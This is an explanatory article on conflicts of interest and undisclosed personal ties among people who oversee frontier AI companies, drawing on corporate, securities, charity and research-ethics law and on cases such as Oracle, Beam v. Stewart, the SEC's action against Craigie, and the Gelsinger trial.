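# Undisclosed Personal Ties and Conflicts of Interest on Bodies Overseeing Frontier AI

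## What a conflict of interest is, and who oversees frontier AI developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Its developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Boards of directors, safety committees, trusts, government offices and expert panels exist partly to check these companies. Many members of these bodies know the people they oversee very well. Some have worked for the companies, invested in them or relied on grants from the same donor, and a few have shared a home with someone they oversee. Any of these ties can create a conflict of interest. The consequences depend a good deal on whether the overseer's colleagues, the public or nobody learns of the tie.

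Oversight of AI companies became front-page news in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to resign, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

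### Primary and secondary interests

Most modern accounts of conflicts of interest start from a distinction that the political theorist Dennis Thompson drew for doctors in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). A professional's primary interest is what the job exists to protect, such as a patient's health, the integrity of a study or, for someone overseeing an AI company, public safety. Secondary interests are other things the person may want, such as money, promotion, or the chance to help a friend. Most of these are respectable, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

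In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on Thompson's work in 2009. It defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. The legal idea is much older and comes from the law on fiduciaries, people bound to act for someone else's benefit. Rodwin argues in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the idea has long had a clear meaning in law and public policy.

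A conflict of interest is defined by risk, so it can exist without misconduct. A judge whose brother is the defendant has a conflict before the trial opens, and still has it if the verdict turns out to be correct. People told they have a conflict often take it as an accusation, and they tend to defend either their record or their decision. The committee's reply to the first defense was that outsiders cannot see motives, and a serious attempt to establish them would mean prying into private lives. Influence can also work without the person noticing, so a sincere denial settles little. Its reply to the second was that most people affected by a decision cannot judge its quality, and those who can may be able to do so only after the harm. Many decisions are also close calls, with decent reasons on each side. That last point applies with some force to a body deciding whether a model is safe to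 release, since its members work from incomplete tests that few outsiders see.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judged by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences reach, and whether anyone reviews the decision afterwards. By these measures, a modest tie can matter a lot on a body that oversees frontier AI, because the consequences of its decisions may reach very far and the public sees little of its reasoning.

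### Five kinds of tie

A director who owns shares in a chip maker has a financial tie when the board votes on buying its chips. A government adviser whose spouse is an executive at an AI company has a family tie to it. A trustee whose closest friend runs the company has a friendship tie, which no register of shareholdings will show. An official has an employment tie when testing the models of a former employer or of a company where they are negotiating a future job. A professor on an expert panel has a funding tie if their laboratory depends on a grant from an AI company.

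Conflict-of-interest rules focus on financial interests. The National Academies committee thought these were easier to measure and compare than other interests, and so easier to regulate fairly, but did not think they were more corrupting. Guidelines for public officials from the OECD (2003), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also cover family interests, personal associations and relationships with people in the same household. This broader scope matters for AI because several of the closest ties between overseers and companies are personal ties, meaning family, romantic, household or close friendship relationships.

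### Appearance and fact

The OECD defines an actual conflict of interest as one in which an official has private interests that could improperly influence official duties. An apparent conflict exists when an official's private interests seem able to do this but in fact are not. Suppose an official is in charge of testing an AI company's models. If the official owns shares in the company, the conflict is actual, even if the tests are fair. If newspapers report the shareholding but the official sold all the shares years ago, the conflict is only apparent. The OECD also recognizes potential conflicts. An official who owns the shares but works on fisheries has a potential conflict, which would become actual if the official moved to the testing office.

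The National Academies committee was wary of distinguishing actual from perceived conflicts. In its view, the distinction leads people to think that a conflict becomes actual only once someone has favoured the secondary interest, which is misconduct. It also lets a suspicion held only by uninformed people be treated as an accusation. The committee's position is still close to the OECD's, because neither requires proof of bias, and the OECD's test is what a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would think. In practice, an apparent conflict disappears once more of the facts are known, while an actual one remains.

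### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and exclusion

Disclosure is the most common remedy and the weakest. It means telling either the body or the public about an interest. Fellow directors who know of an interest can ask a colleague to leave the room, while members of the public can give the decision less weight or ask why the board did nothing. The OECD accepts disclosure inside the organisation for junior officials, but considers public disclosure more appropriate the more senior the official is. It also warns that declaring an interest does not resolve the conflict.

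Experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the person being advised worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisors, and paid them more for accuracy. Some advisors earned money only when the estimate was too high. When the estimators were told this, the advisors exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough and earned less than estimators who were not told. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah suggest two reasons in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011): advisors inflate their advice to offset the expected discount, and they feel freer to mislead once they have disclosed the conflict.

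They also describe an experiment in which an advisor could gain by steering someone towards the worse of two die-rolls for prizes. Of those who got the bad advice, 52 percent took it without disclosure and 81 percent took it with disclosure. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but it also made refusing feel like calling the advisor corrupt. The pressure eased when people chose in private or when a third party secretly warned them.

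Boards differ in that directors deal with each other for years and can consult their own lawyers, and some experiments find that feedback, sanctions and social norms soften the perverse effects of disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that such findings justify relying on disclosure, arguing that many of the favourable experiments make it unrealistically plain that the advisor is lying on purpose, whereas professionals are often biased without meaning to be. The awkwardness of refusing a colleague, at least, seems likely to carry over to a boardroom.

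Recusal goes further, because the person takes no part in the decision. Full recusal means not voting, joining the discussion or receiving the papers. The OECD recommends recusal for conflicts that seldom recur and a change of duties for those that recur often. Recusal suits a director with a stake in one supplier much better than an overseer with a tie to the company itself, who would have to sit out most of the work. The researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI in September 2026, also advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in the government role. That protects the tests but deprives CAISI of an expert evaluator.

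Divestment removes the interest by having the person sell the shares. In a milder version, the person puts them in a blind trust, whose manager makes the investment decisions without telling the owner. For financial interests, divestment works better than recusal because the person can still do the whole job. It cannot resolve a conflict that comes from a marriage or a friendship, so for personal ties there is no step between recusal and exclusion, which means keeping the person off the body or requiring them to resign. Exclusion is the only remedy that works for every kind of tie, but it also has the greatest drawbacks, and the OECD cautions that very strict rules may deter people from serving at all.

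A waiver, unlike a recusal, is formal permission to take part despite a declared interest, usually granted because the body needs the person's knowledge. The National Academies committee gave the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery and whose help may be necessary to design a safe early trial. US federal ethics law allows waivers for officials with financial interests on similar grounds. A waiver does not reduce the risk, but it does mean that a named person has weighed it. A body cannot waive an interest or ask for a recusal until it knows about the interest, so these steps usually depend on disclosure, even though disclosure is weak by itself.

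### Who can check the developers

A company's directors hire and dismiss its chief executive, and shareholders ordinarily elect the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both altered that arrangement.

OpenAI's commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

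This power is strong on paper, but the chief executive or a delegate ordinarily decides whether to release a model, and the committee has to step in, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, which OpenAI defends in *Our structure* as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a condition that at least two Foundation directors be off the company's board within a year. Neither Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, nor Christiano now sits on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, points out that two other new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties may create a conflict, but the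 group offers no evidence that they have swayed a decision. The Foundation also has a stake in the company, which was 26 percent when the restructuring closed, then worth about $130 billion.

At Anthropic the extra body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no Anthropic equity and appoint four of the company's seven directors. Trustee-appointed directors now make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic. The Trust can replace directors but does not itself rule on models. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on releases. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the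 document as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The ban on equity covers financial ties but not friendship or past employment, and Anthropic's own board chose the first trustees.

The other three developers have more conventional arrangements. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and is overseen by Alphabet's board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts on the company's social networks and has no say over AI models. Elon Musk merged the AI company xAI into SpaceX, which he controls, and SpaceX's board now oversees it. Fan and Nguyen, writing while xAI was still separate, discussed Musk's conflicts of interest under a separate heading. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the three has given an independent body a stated power to stop a release.

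Outside the companies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models before or after release. Neither was set up with legal power to block a model, so their influence depends on access, technical skill and how much attention ministers give the results. Individual advisers have even less formal power, but may help write policy. Members of the United Nations' international scientific panel on AI assess evidence for governments but cannot give orders to companies. A conflict of interest on such a panel threatens the credibility of its findings more than it affects any single release.

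### Why the ties are so dense

Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge their risks, and most of them learned how at the companies or at a handful of closely connected nonprofits. Christiano led alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Christiano then founded a research nonprofit, served among Anthropic's first trustees, evaluated models for the US government, and returned to OpenAI as a Foundation director. Each appointment makes sense on its own, and a selection committee would have found few candidates with the same expertise but without that history.

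Funding is also concentrated. Fan and Nguyen describe a "bubble" of venture funds and large technology companies with interwoven investments in the same AI startups. Philanthropic funding is even more concentrated. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded a large share of nonprofit work on AI safety, so a researcher who has never taken money from a company may still share a funder with many others in the field.

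Personal ties also arise from geography. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, and colleagues and friends in the Bay Area often live together because housing is expensive. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it publicly disclosed that its executive director shared a house with two OpenAI researchers.

People also move quickly between government and AI developers. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, to advise on national security. Governments want the exchange of knowledge that such moves bring, but the OECD reports that most of its member countries do not know whether they adequately limit the risks, and only nine collect data on how often the moves occur.

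## What company and charity law ask of directors

Long before AI developers needed oversight, courts were ruling on whether directors could judge their friends fairly. The most detailed American case law comes from Delaware, where OpenAI Group PBC, Anthropic and most of the largest US companies are incorporated. Elon Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rules do not bind its board.

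Directors owe their company a duty of loyalty: they must put its interests ahead of their own and those of people close to them. Delaware courts usually consider directors' friendships in derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, often against its own executives. The claim belongs to the company, so the shareholder must normally ask the board to bring it. A court excuses the shareholder from asking only if at least half of the directors could not consider the request fairly. Judges therefore rule on directors' independence at the start of a case, mostly from the facts in the complaint. They ask whether those facts raise a reasonable doubt that a director is independent.

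### How close a friendship must be

In January 2001 four directors of the software company Oracle sold shares for more than $930 million. On 1 March the company announced that it would miss its forecast, and the share price fell 21 percent in a day. Shareholders sued, alleging insider trading, and Oracle's board appointed a special litigation committee to investigate the claims. The committee's two members, both tenured professors at Stanford University, had joined the board after the sales. Its lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses, and the committee advised Oracle in a 1,110-page report not to pursue the claims.

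In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), Judge Leo Strine refused to dismiss the case on the recommendation of a committee of Oracle directors. Strine then sat on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. The committee's report had disclosed that one of the accused directors, Michael Boskin, was a Stanford professor and that another, Donald Lucas, had given the university money. Once the plaintiffs could demand evidence, they found more ties. Boskin had taught one of the committee members, Joseph Grundfest, and both sat on the steering committee of the same Stanford research institute. Lucas chaired the institute's advisory board, and the institute's conference center bore his name. He had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money, and a family foundation he chaired had given $11.7 million. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had been discussing a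 $170 million scholarship program at Stanford.

None of this threatened the professors' jobs, and neither of them raised funds for the university. The committee argued that directors lose their independence only when someone else dominates and controls them. Strine answered that, under this test, a rich man could investigate his equally rich brother on the same board because neither needed the other's money, which no sensible person would accept. Directors also act out of friendship and collegiality, he wrote, and they care about their standing in their institutions. Strine did not infer that Grundfest would be lenient with Boskin, and thought he might even be harsher. His concern was that anyone in Grundfest's position would have the tie on his mind, whichever way he decided.

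The burden of proof strongly influenced the outcome, because a special litigation committee has to prove its own independence. The omissions from the report also weighed heavily. The members said they had not known the extent of the gifts, but Strine thought this made their investigation look worse, since the ties were easy to discover. He also considered the seriousness of the decision, reasoning that it is easier to refuse a colleague's proposal than to accuse the colleague of a crime.

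A year later the Delaware Supreme Court made it much harder to challenge a director's independence on the basis of friendship. Monica Beam, a shareholder in Martha Stewart's media company, wanted to sue Stewart over the harm her allegedly illegal sale of another company's shares had done to the company. Two of the six directors, including Stewart, could not judge the matter impartially, so Beam needed to cast doubt on the independence of only one more. She pointed to Darla Moore, whose close friendship with Stewart had featured in *Fortune* magazine. She also pointed to Naomi Seligman, who had contacted a publisher at Stewart's request about a biography critical of Stewart.

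Veasey (2004), in *Beam ex rel. Martha Stewart Living Omnimedia, Inc. v. Stewart*, held for the full court that directors' social ties to Stewart did not defeat the presumption that they were faithful to the company, even though she controlled 94 percent of the votes. Going to the same weddings and calling each other friends is not enough. Some friendships are as close as family or closer, and these can defeat the presumption, but the plaintiff has to give specific facts suggesting that the director would sooner risk their own reputation than the relationship. The trial judge had called the independence of one director, Moore, a close call, but the Supreme Court did not think it was close.

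The rulings seem to conflict, but Veasey pointed out that the burdens of proof were opposite. Oracle's committee had to show that it was "above reproach", and the plaintiffs could demand evidence about its ties. Beam had to overcome a presumption using what she could learn from outside the company. Veasey suggested that she might have learned more by using a shareholder's right to inspect the company's books, for example about how the board chose its members. But a company's books seldom contain the intimate details of a friendship, so a shareholder may fail this test because the friends were discreet, even if they were close.

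A friendship did affect the outcome of a 2016 case. Insiders at the games company Zynga, including its controlling shareholder, Mark Pincus, had sold shares for $236.7 million shortly before an earnings report that sent the price down. In *Sandys Ex Rel. Zynga Inc. v. Pincus*, Strine (2016), then chief justice, wrote for the majority that there was reasonable doubt about the independence of one director, Ellen Siminoff, whom Zynga's board had classed as independent. She and her husband owned a small private plane with Pincus. The court inferred that the two families were very close friends, because few people share a plane and doing so takes money and constant coordination.

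The court also doubted the independence of two directors who were partners at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which had invested in Zynga and in a company that Pincus's wife co-founded. The board had not classed them as independent, and Strine saw no reason to presume that they were. Justice Karen Valihura dissented. The complaint had described the plane as a business relationship and gave no facts about its value, and the plaintiff's lawyer could add nothing about the friendship when the trial judge asked. The majority too was unimpressed by the lawyer's research, and suggested that an internet search would probably have revealed more.

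The court had already softened its tone between *Beam* and *Sandys*. In *Sanchez* (2015), it accepted doubts about the independence of a director who had been friends with the interested party for fifty years and whose main job was at a company the friend could influence. The court called the friendships in *Beam* "thin", according to The Race to the Bottom's *Director Independence and Reversing Beam v. Stewart (Part 2)*.

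Gratitude can compromise a director's independence just as friendship can. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, considered the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. The plaintiff needed to raise doubt about the independence of eight directors, and the trial court had found doubt about seven. The Supreme Court added W. J. Rankin, the retired chief financial officer. The chief executive's father had hired Rankin as an assistant in 1981 and promoted him five years later, and the family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after him. Rankin had once voted against letting the chief executive chair the board, which the trial court took as a sign of independence. The Supreme Court gave that vote little weight because voting against someone is much easier than suing them.

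*Marchand* also concerned directors' duty to oversee safety. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to pass on safety reports, and the complaint alleged that the directors were never told about repeated positive tests for listeria. Atkins and Lockwood (2019) explain in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* that the court treated this failure of oversight as a possible breach of the duty of loyalty. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Model safety seems about as central to a frontier AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker, so the developer's directors could plausibly face a similar claim.

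Most attempts to disqualify directors over personal ties probably still fail. One such suit concerned a plan that would have let Mark Zuckerberg keep control of Facebook, now Meta, while giving away most of his shares. Several directors had business or social links to him. The court looked closely at these relationships but found no reasonable doubt about the independence of the directors at issue, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Delaware Courts’ Evolving View of Director Independence*.

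### The presumption that Delaware added in 2025

On 25 March 2025 Delaware rewrote section 144 of its General Corporation Law (DGCL), which governs deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a personal interest. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that many observers saw the change as an effort to keep companies from moving to other states after a series of unwelcome court decisions. Courts now cannot block such a deal or award damages for it if it qualifies for a "safe harbor". To qualify, a deal usually needs approval from either disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders who know the material facts. A controlling shareholder who wants to take the company private needs both approvals.

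Under the statute, a director is not disinterested if they have a material relationship with someone who has a material interest in the deal. A material relationship is a family, financial, professional, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity, so a friendship can qualify.

For listed companies, however, the amended section also requires courts to presume that directors are disinterested in a deal if they are not parties to it and the board has determined that they meet the stock exchange's test of independence. This presumption is hard to defeat because a shareholder can rebut it only with "substantial and particularized facts", a phrase that Duane Morris' *Court of Chancery Provides First Interpretation of DGCL Section 144(d)(2)* quotes from the statute. If the deal involves a controlling shareholder, the board has to apply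 the exchange's criteria as though that person were the company. Under the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a director's nomination by an interested person is not in itself evidence against the director.

Shareholders challenged the new law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, arguing that it took away powers that Delaware's constitution gives to the Court of Chancery and wiped out claims that had arisen before it passed. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026 (Paul Weiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*).

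It was unclear whether the presumption applied only to the safe harbors. The Court of Chancery addressed this on 15 June 2026 in *Ayers v. Foley*, a suit against directors of the title insurer Fidelity National Financial. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144* (2026) reports that the presumption also applies when a court decides whether a shareholder must first ask the board to sue, which was the question in *Beam*, *Sandys* and *Marchand*. If Zynga's board had also cleared Siminoff of ties to Pincus, she would probably have a much stronger presumption in her favor today, and a shared plane might not overcome it.

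Even with this protection, directors who award pay to themselves must be ready to show that it is fair, as Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened* points out. The safe harbors also depend on candor. In a merger case on the Delaware Courts website, the Court of Chancery declined to apply them at an early stage, partly because shareholders might have voted on misleading information. The court let claims proceed against the chief executive and a director who had secretly negotiated a lucrative consulting arrangement, but dismissed the other directors from the case.

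### What the stock exchanges and the SEC count

The presumption gives new importance to rules that the exchanges wrote for a different purpose. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and both leave each company's board to decide which directors are independent. The board must find that a director has no material relationship with the company under the New York rules, or no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment under Nasdaq's. Both exchanges also list ties that automatically prevent a director from counting as independent.

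| Automatic bar | New York Stock Exchange | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The director worked for the company, or a family member was an executive officer, in the past three years | Same |
| Pay from the company, apart from directors' fees | More than $120,000 in any twelve months of the past three years, to the director or a family member | Same |
| Payments between the company and another firm | The director works for the firm, or a family member is an executive officer of it, and payments in any of the past three fiscal years exceeded $1 million or 2 percent of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater | The director or a family member is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of the firm, and payments in the current or past three fiscal years exceeded $200,000 or 5 percent of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |
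| Family | Spouse, parents, children, siblings, close in-laws, and anyone sharing the home except domestic employees | Spouse, parents, children, siblings, and anyone living in the home |

On both exchanges, a relative's pay for a non-executive job at the company does not count towards the $120,000 limit. Neither exchange treats a director as independent if the director has certain recent ties to the company's auditor, or is an executive at another firm whose pay committee includes one of the company's executives.

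These limits are easy to apply and catch many financial conflicts, but they cover personal ties unevenly. A romantic partner counts as family only if they share the director's home. A director who left the company's staff more than three years ago passes the employment test, even if strong loyalties remain. A close friend of the chief executive passes every automatic test as long as no money has changed hands. The board can still find under its general test that such a friend is not independent, but only if it knows about the friendship.

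The exchange tests also classify a director as independent or not for all purposes. Strine criticized such definitions in *Oracle* as "blanket labels" that ignore the decision at issue, and Veasey insisted that judges must ask from whom a director is independent, and for what purpose. A friend of the chief executive may be able to choose an auditor but still be a poor choice to investigate the chief executive.

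The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale and trading of shares, has a separate rule on related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and one of its directors, executives, large owners or their close family. Under Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, a public company must describe any such deal worth more than $120,000 if the person has a material interest in it. The dollar threshold may be lower for smaller companies. Large owners are those with more than 5 percent of the company's voting shares, and close family includes step-relatives, in-laws and anyone who shares the household, apart from tenants and employees. The company must name the person, state the value of the deal and explain its policy for approving such deals.

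Item 404 works well for a company that buys software from a director's start-up. It does not cover a friendship, or even large gifts between friends, because the company is not a party to them. Another SEC rule, Item 407, fills part of the gap by requiring a company to identify its independent directors and describe, by category, the other relationships the board considered before classing them as independent. This too depends on the board knowing about the relationship.

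### An undisclosed friendship at Church & Dwight

In September 2024 the SEC acted against James Craigie, a director of Church & Dwight who had not told the board about his friendship with a senior executive. Craigie had been chief executive of the company, which makes Arm & Hammer baking soda, and later stood for election as an independent director. According to the SEC's order, he and the executive were close friends who often went on vacation together, and Craigie paid more than $100,000 towards the trips of the executive and the executive's spouse.

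The board was looking for a new chief executive, and Craigie was friends with an executive who was a possible candidate. The SEC found that Craigie gave the executive confidential information about the search and told the executive to hide their friendship from others at the company so that Craigie would not seem biased.

Directors and executives may legally be friends, and no automatic bar in the exchange tests covered this friendship. The SEC relied instead on section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 14a-9, which prohibit misleading statements in proxy materials, the documents a company sends shareholders before they vote. Church & Dwight had told its shareholders that Craigie was independent. The SEC found that he had caused that statement to be misleading by not telling the board about the friendship. Without admitting or denying the findings, Craigie agreed to pay a $175,000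 civil penalty and not to serve as an officer or director of a public company for five years.

The order did not depend on showing that the friendship had changed the outcome of the search. That makes it a useful precedent for ties that leave no financial trace, but it does not create a general duty to tell the public about one's friends. Craigie could have met his obligation by telling the other directors, who could then have decided that he was not independent or kept him out of the search. The case was also unusually clear because he had stood for election as an independent director, spent a lot of money on the friendship and asked the friend to conceal it. A director who only has dinner with an executive every month would be much harder to pursue.

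### What charity law adds

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so its board works under different rules from a company's. Charity directors owe a duty of loyalty, as company directors do. But charities have no shareholders, so derivative suits like those Beam and Sandys brought seldom arise. The main enforcers are state attorneys general and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency.

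Federal tax law does not require a charity to have a conflict-of-interest policy, but the IRS publishes a model one and asks about such policies every year. Under the model policy, a director must tell the board about any financial interest in a proposed deal. The director may make a presentation but must leave while the others discuss and vote. The remaining directors decide whether there is a conflict and consider whether the charity could get a better deal elsewhere. They can approve the deal only if a majority of the disinterested directors find it fair and in the charity's interest, and the minutes must record what happened. The disclosure goes to the board, and the public may never learn of it.

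Most larger charities file Form 990, an annual tax return that the public can read. In Part VI, a charity must state how many of its voting directors are independent and whether any director, officer or key employee has a family or business relationship with another. It must also say whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether it requires people to disclose their interests each year, and how it monitors and enforces the policy. Schedule L covers certain loans, grants and business deals involving insiders and their families.

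A charity can answer all of this truthfully without revealing a director's tie to a different organization. For example, the question about family relationships does not cover a director's marriage to an executive at a competitor of the charity's AI company, because the spouse has no position at the charity. The definition of a family relationship also leaves out friends and unmarried partners. Directors may disclose some of these ties in their annual statements to the board, depending on the wording of the charity's policy, but those statements stay inside the charity.

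The financial rules are stricter. Under section 4958 of the tax code, insiders who receive more from a public charity than their services or property are worth owe a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and another 200 percent if they do not repay the excess in time. Charities gain some protection if directors without a conflict compare the payment with similar ones before approving it and record their reasons.

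State law varies. New York requires most of its charities to adopt a conflict policy and bars the person with the conflict from attending the board's deliberations or voting. In California, paid staff and their close relatives may make up no more than 49 percent of a charity's directors. If a director there has a material financial interest in a deal, the other directors must normally know of that interest, approve the deal in advance, and conclude that the charity could not reasonably get better terms. These rules apply to charities formed in those states, while the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit. Still, charity law fairly consistently sets detailed procedures for directors who stand to gain money and leaves most ties of affection to the board's own policy.

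### Which duties begin with a listing

Many of the rules on director independence do not apply to a company until it lists its shares. Directors of a private Delaware company still owe a duty of loyalty, and courts can examine their friendships, as they did in *Marchand*, which involved an unlisted company. A private company can also use the safe harbors in section 144. But its directors do not receive the 2025 presumption, it does not have to appoint independent directors, and it has no general duty to publish related-party transactions. The proxy rules that the SEC used against Craigie do not normally apply either, although a private company with a very large number of shareholders may have to register with the SEC and then follow those rules.

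Directors of private start-ups often have an open stake in the company. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually insist on board seats when they invest, to help manage the risk. These directors can influence who runs the company and whether it is sold. Everyone on the board knows of these ties, which makes them easier to handle than a hidden friendship, but the public may know little about them.

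Delaware law also limits who can enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public purpose at public benefit corporations such as OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic. Only shareholders can sue, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. Members of the public who think a conflict of interest has led a board to neglect safety cannot sue to enforce this duty.

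Before its shares start trading, a company must file a prospectus that includes its related-party transactions for the last three fiscal years. Anthropic has already had to report these, and OpenAI will have to do the same if it goes ahead with its planned listing. The exchanges phase in their independence rules after listing. A newly listed company needs one independent member on its audit committee at the start and a majority within 90 days. Within a year, the committee must be fully independent and the whole board must have an independent majority.

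The exchange does not require a controlled company, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors, to have a majority of independent directors. Meta is a controlled company because of Zuckerberg's votes. The exemption does not extend to the audit committee, whose members must all be independent and may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company.

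## What research ethics and scientific advisory bodies ask of members

The case against Craigie depended on his failure to disclose. In the best-known conflict of interest in medical research, by contrast, the university had known about the interest for years, and the patients had signed a form that mentioned it.

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, had a mild form of an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot properly process ammonia. In September 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania trial of gene transfer, in which doctors used a modified virus to carry a working gene into the liver. The trial aimed to find a safe dose, so he could not expect to benefit from it. He had a severe immune reaction to the virus and died four days after the infusion. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes this as the first death directly attributed to gene transfer.

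James Wilson, who ran the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and sponsored the trial, had helped found Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries. By 1999 he and his immediate family owned 30 percent of Genovo, and the university owned 3.2 percent. The company paid the institute more than $4 million a year.

The university's conflict-of-interest committee had examined this arrangement in 1995. Its members asked how Wilson could assure them that his stake would not affect his decisions. The draft minutes of one meeting also recorded a question about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes left it out. The committee let Wilson keep his shares, provided that they carried no votes and that he stayed off the company's scientific advisory board. These conditions reduced his control over Genovo, but he still stood to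 gain if the trial succeeded. Telling patients about financial interests was highly unusual at the time, but the consent form said in one sentence that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in "a successful outcome". It did not say how large that interest was.

After Gelsinger died, it emerged that his liver had been working too poorly on the day of the infusion for him to qualify under the trial's rules. The researchers had also failed to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) promptly about serious liver toxicity in earlier participants and about monkeys that had died after much higher doses. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital each agreed to pay a little over $500,000 to settle the government's civil charges, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his clinical research until 2010. None of them admitted the allegations.

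Steinbrook found no evidence that the financial interests were related to the death. But because the interests existed, neither Wilson nor the university could effectively answer the charge that they had pursued the research for money. Strine had made a similar point about the Stanford professors at Oracle, whose ties would have cast doubt on their report whatever they decided.

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who advised on the trial's ethics, also had a tie to it as a member of Wilson's department. He favored enrolling adults with mild disease instead of dying infants. There were good arguments for that choice, since parents of a dying child may find it hard to give proper consent, and Steinbrook thinks either choice was defensible. Gelsinger's family named Caplan in their lawsuit, but he was no longer a defendant once the parties settled.

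The university tightened its rules before the government did. In 2000 an outside panel advised that it might be unwise for researchers or the university to hold shares in connection with clinical trials, even if the shares had no practical effect. A 2003 policy barred the university's clinical investigators from owning any part of an unlisted company that sponsored their trial, or more than $10,000 of shares in a listed one, during the trial and for a year afterwards. The conflict-of-interest committee could make exceptions in "compelling circumstances". Federal health officials issued non-binding guidance on financial interests in 2004, but as of 2007 there were no new federal regulations to protect research participants.

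### Rules for reviewers, researchers and authors

A US institution usually needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before it can carry out federally funded research on people. Under the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on such research, IRB members may not take part in reviewing any project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to provide information the board requests (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). This applies to the first review and every later one. The provision is not limited to financial interests, so a marriage or a close friendship could count. Each board must also have at least one member who does not work for the institution and has no immediate family there.

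A member with a conflict of interest usually leaves the room. Florida State University's *Conflicting Interests of IRB Members* tells members to notify the chair, stay only to answer questions about the research, and leave for the discussion and vote. If the review takes place outside a meeting, the member returns all the materials. The provision has no waiver for members whose expertise the board needs. A board can manage without one because it reviews many unrelated projects, and few members have a stake in more than a handful of them.

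A separate rule covers researchers. In 1995, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued *Objectivity in Research*, which required scientists applying for its research funding to disclose significant financial interests to an official at their institution. The original threshold was $10,000, and HHS lowered it to $5,000 in 2011. The rule (42 CFR part 50, subpart F) was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal regulations.

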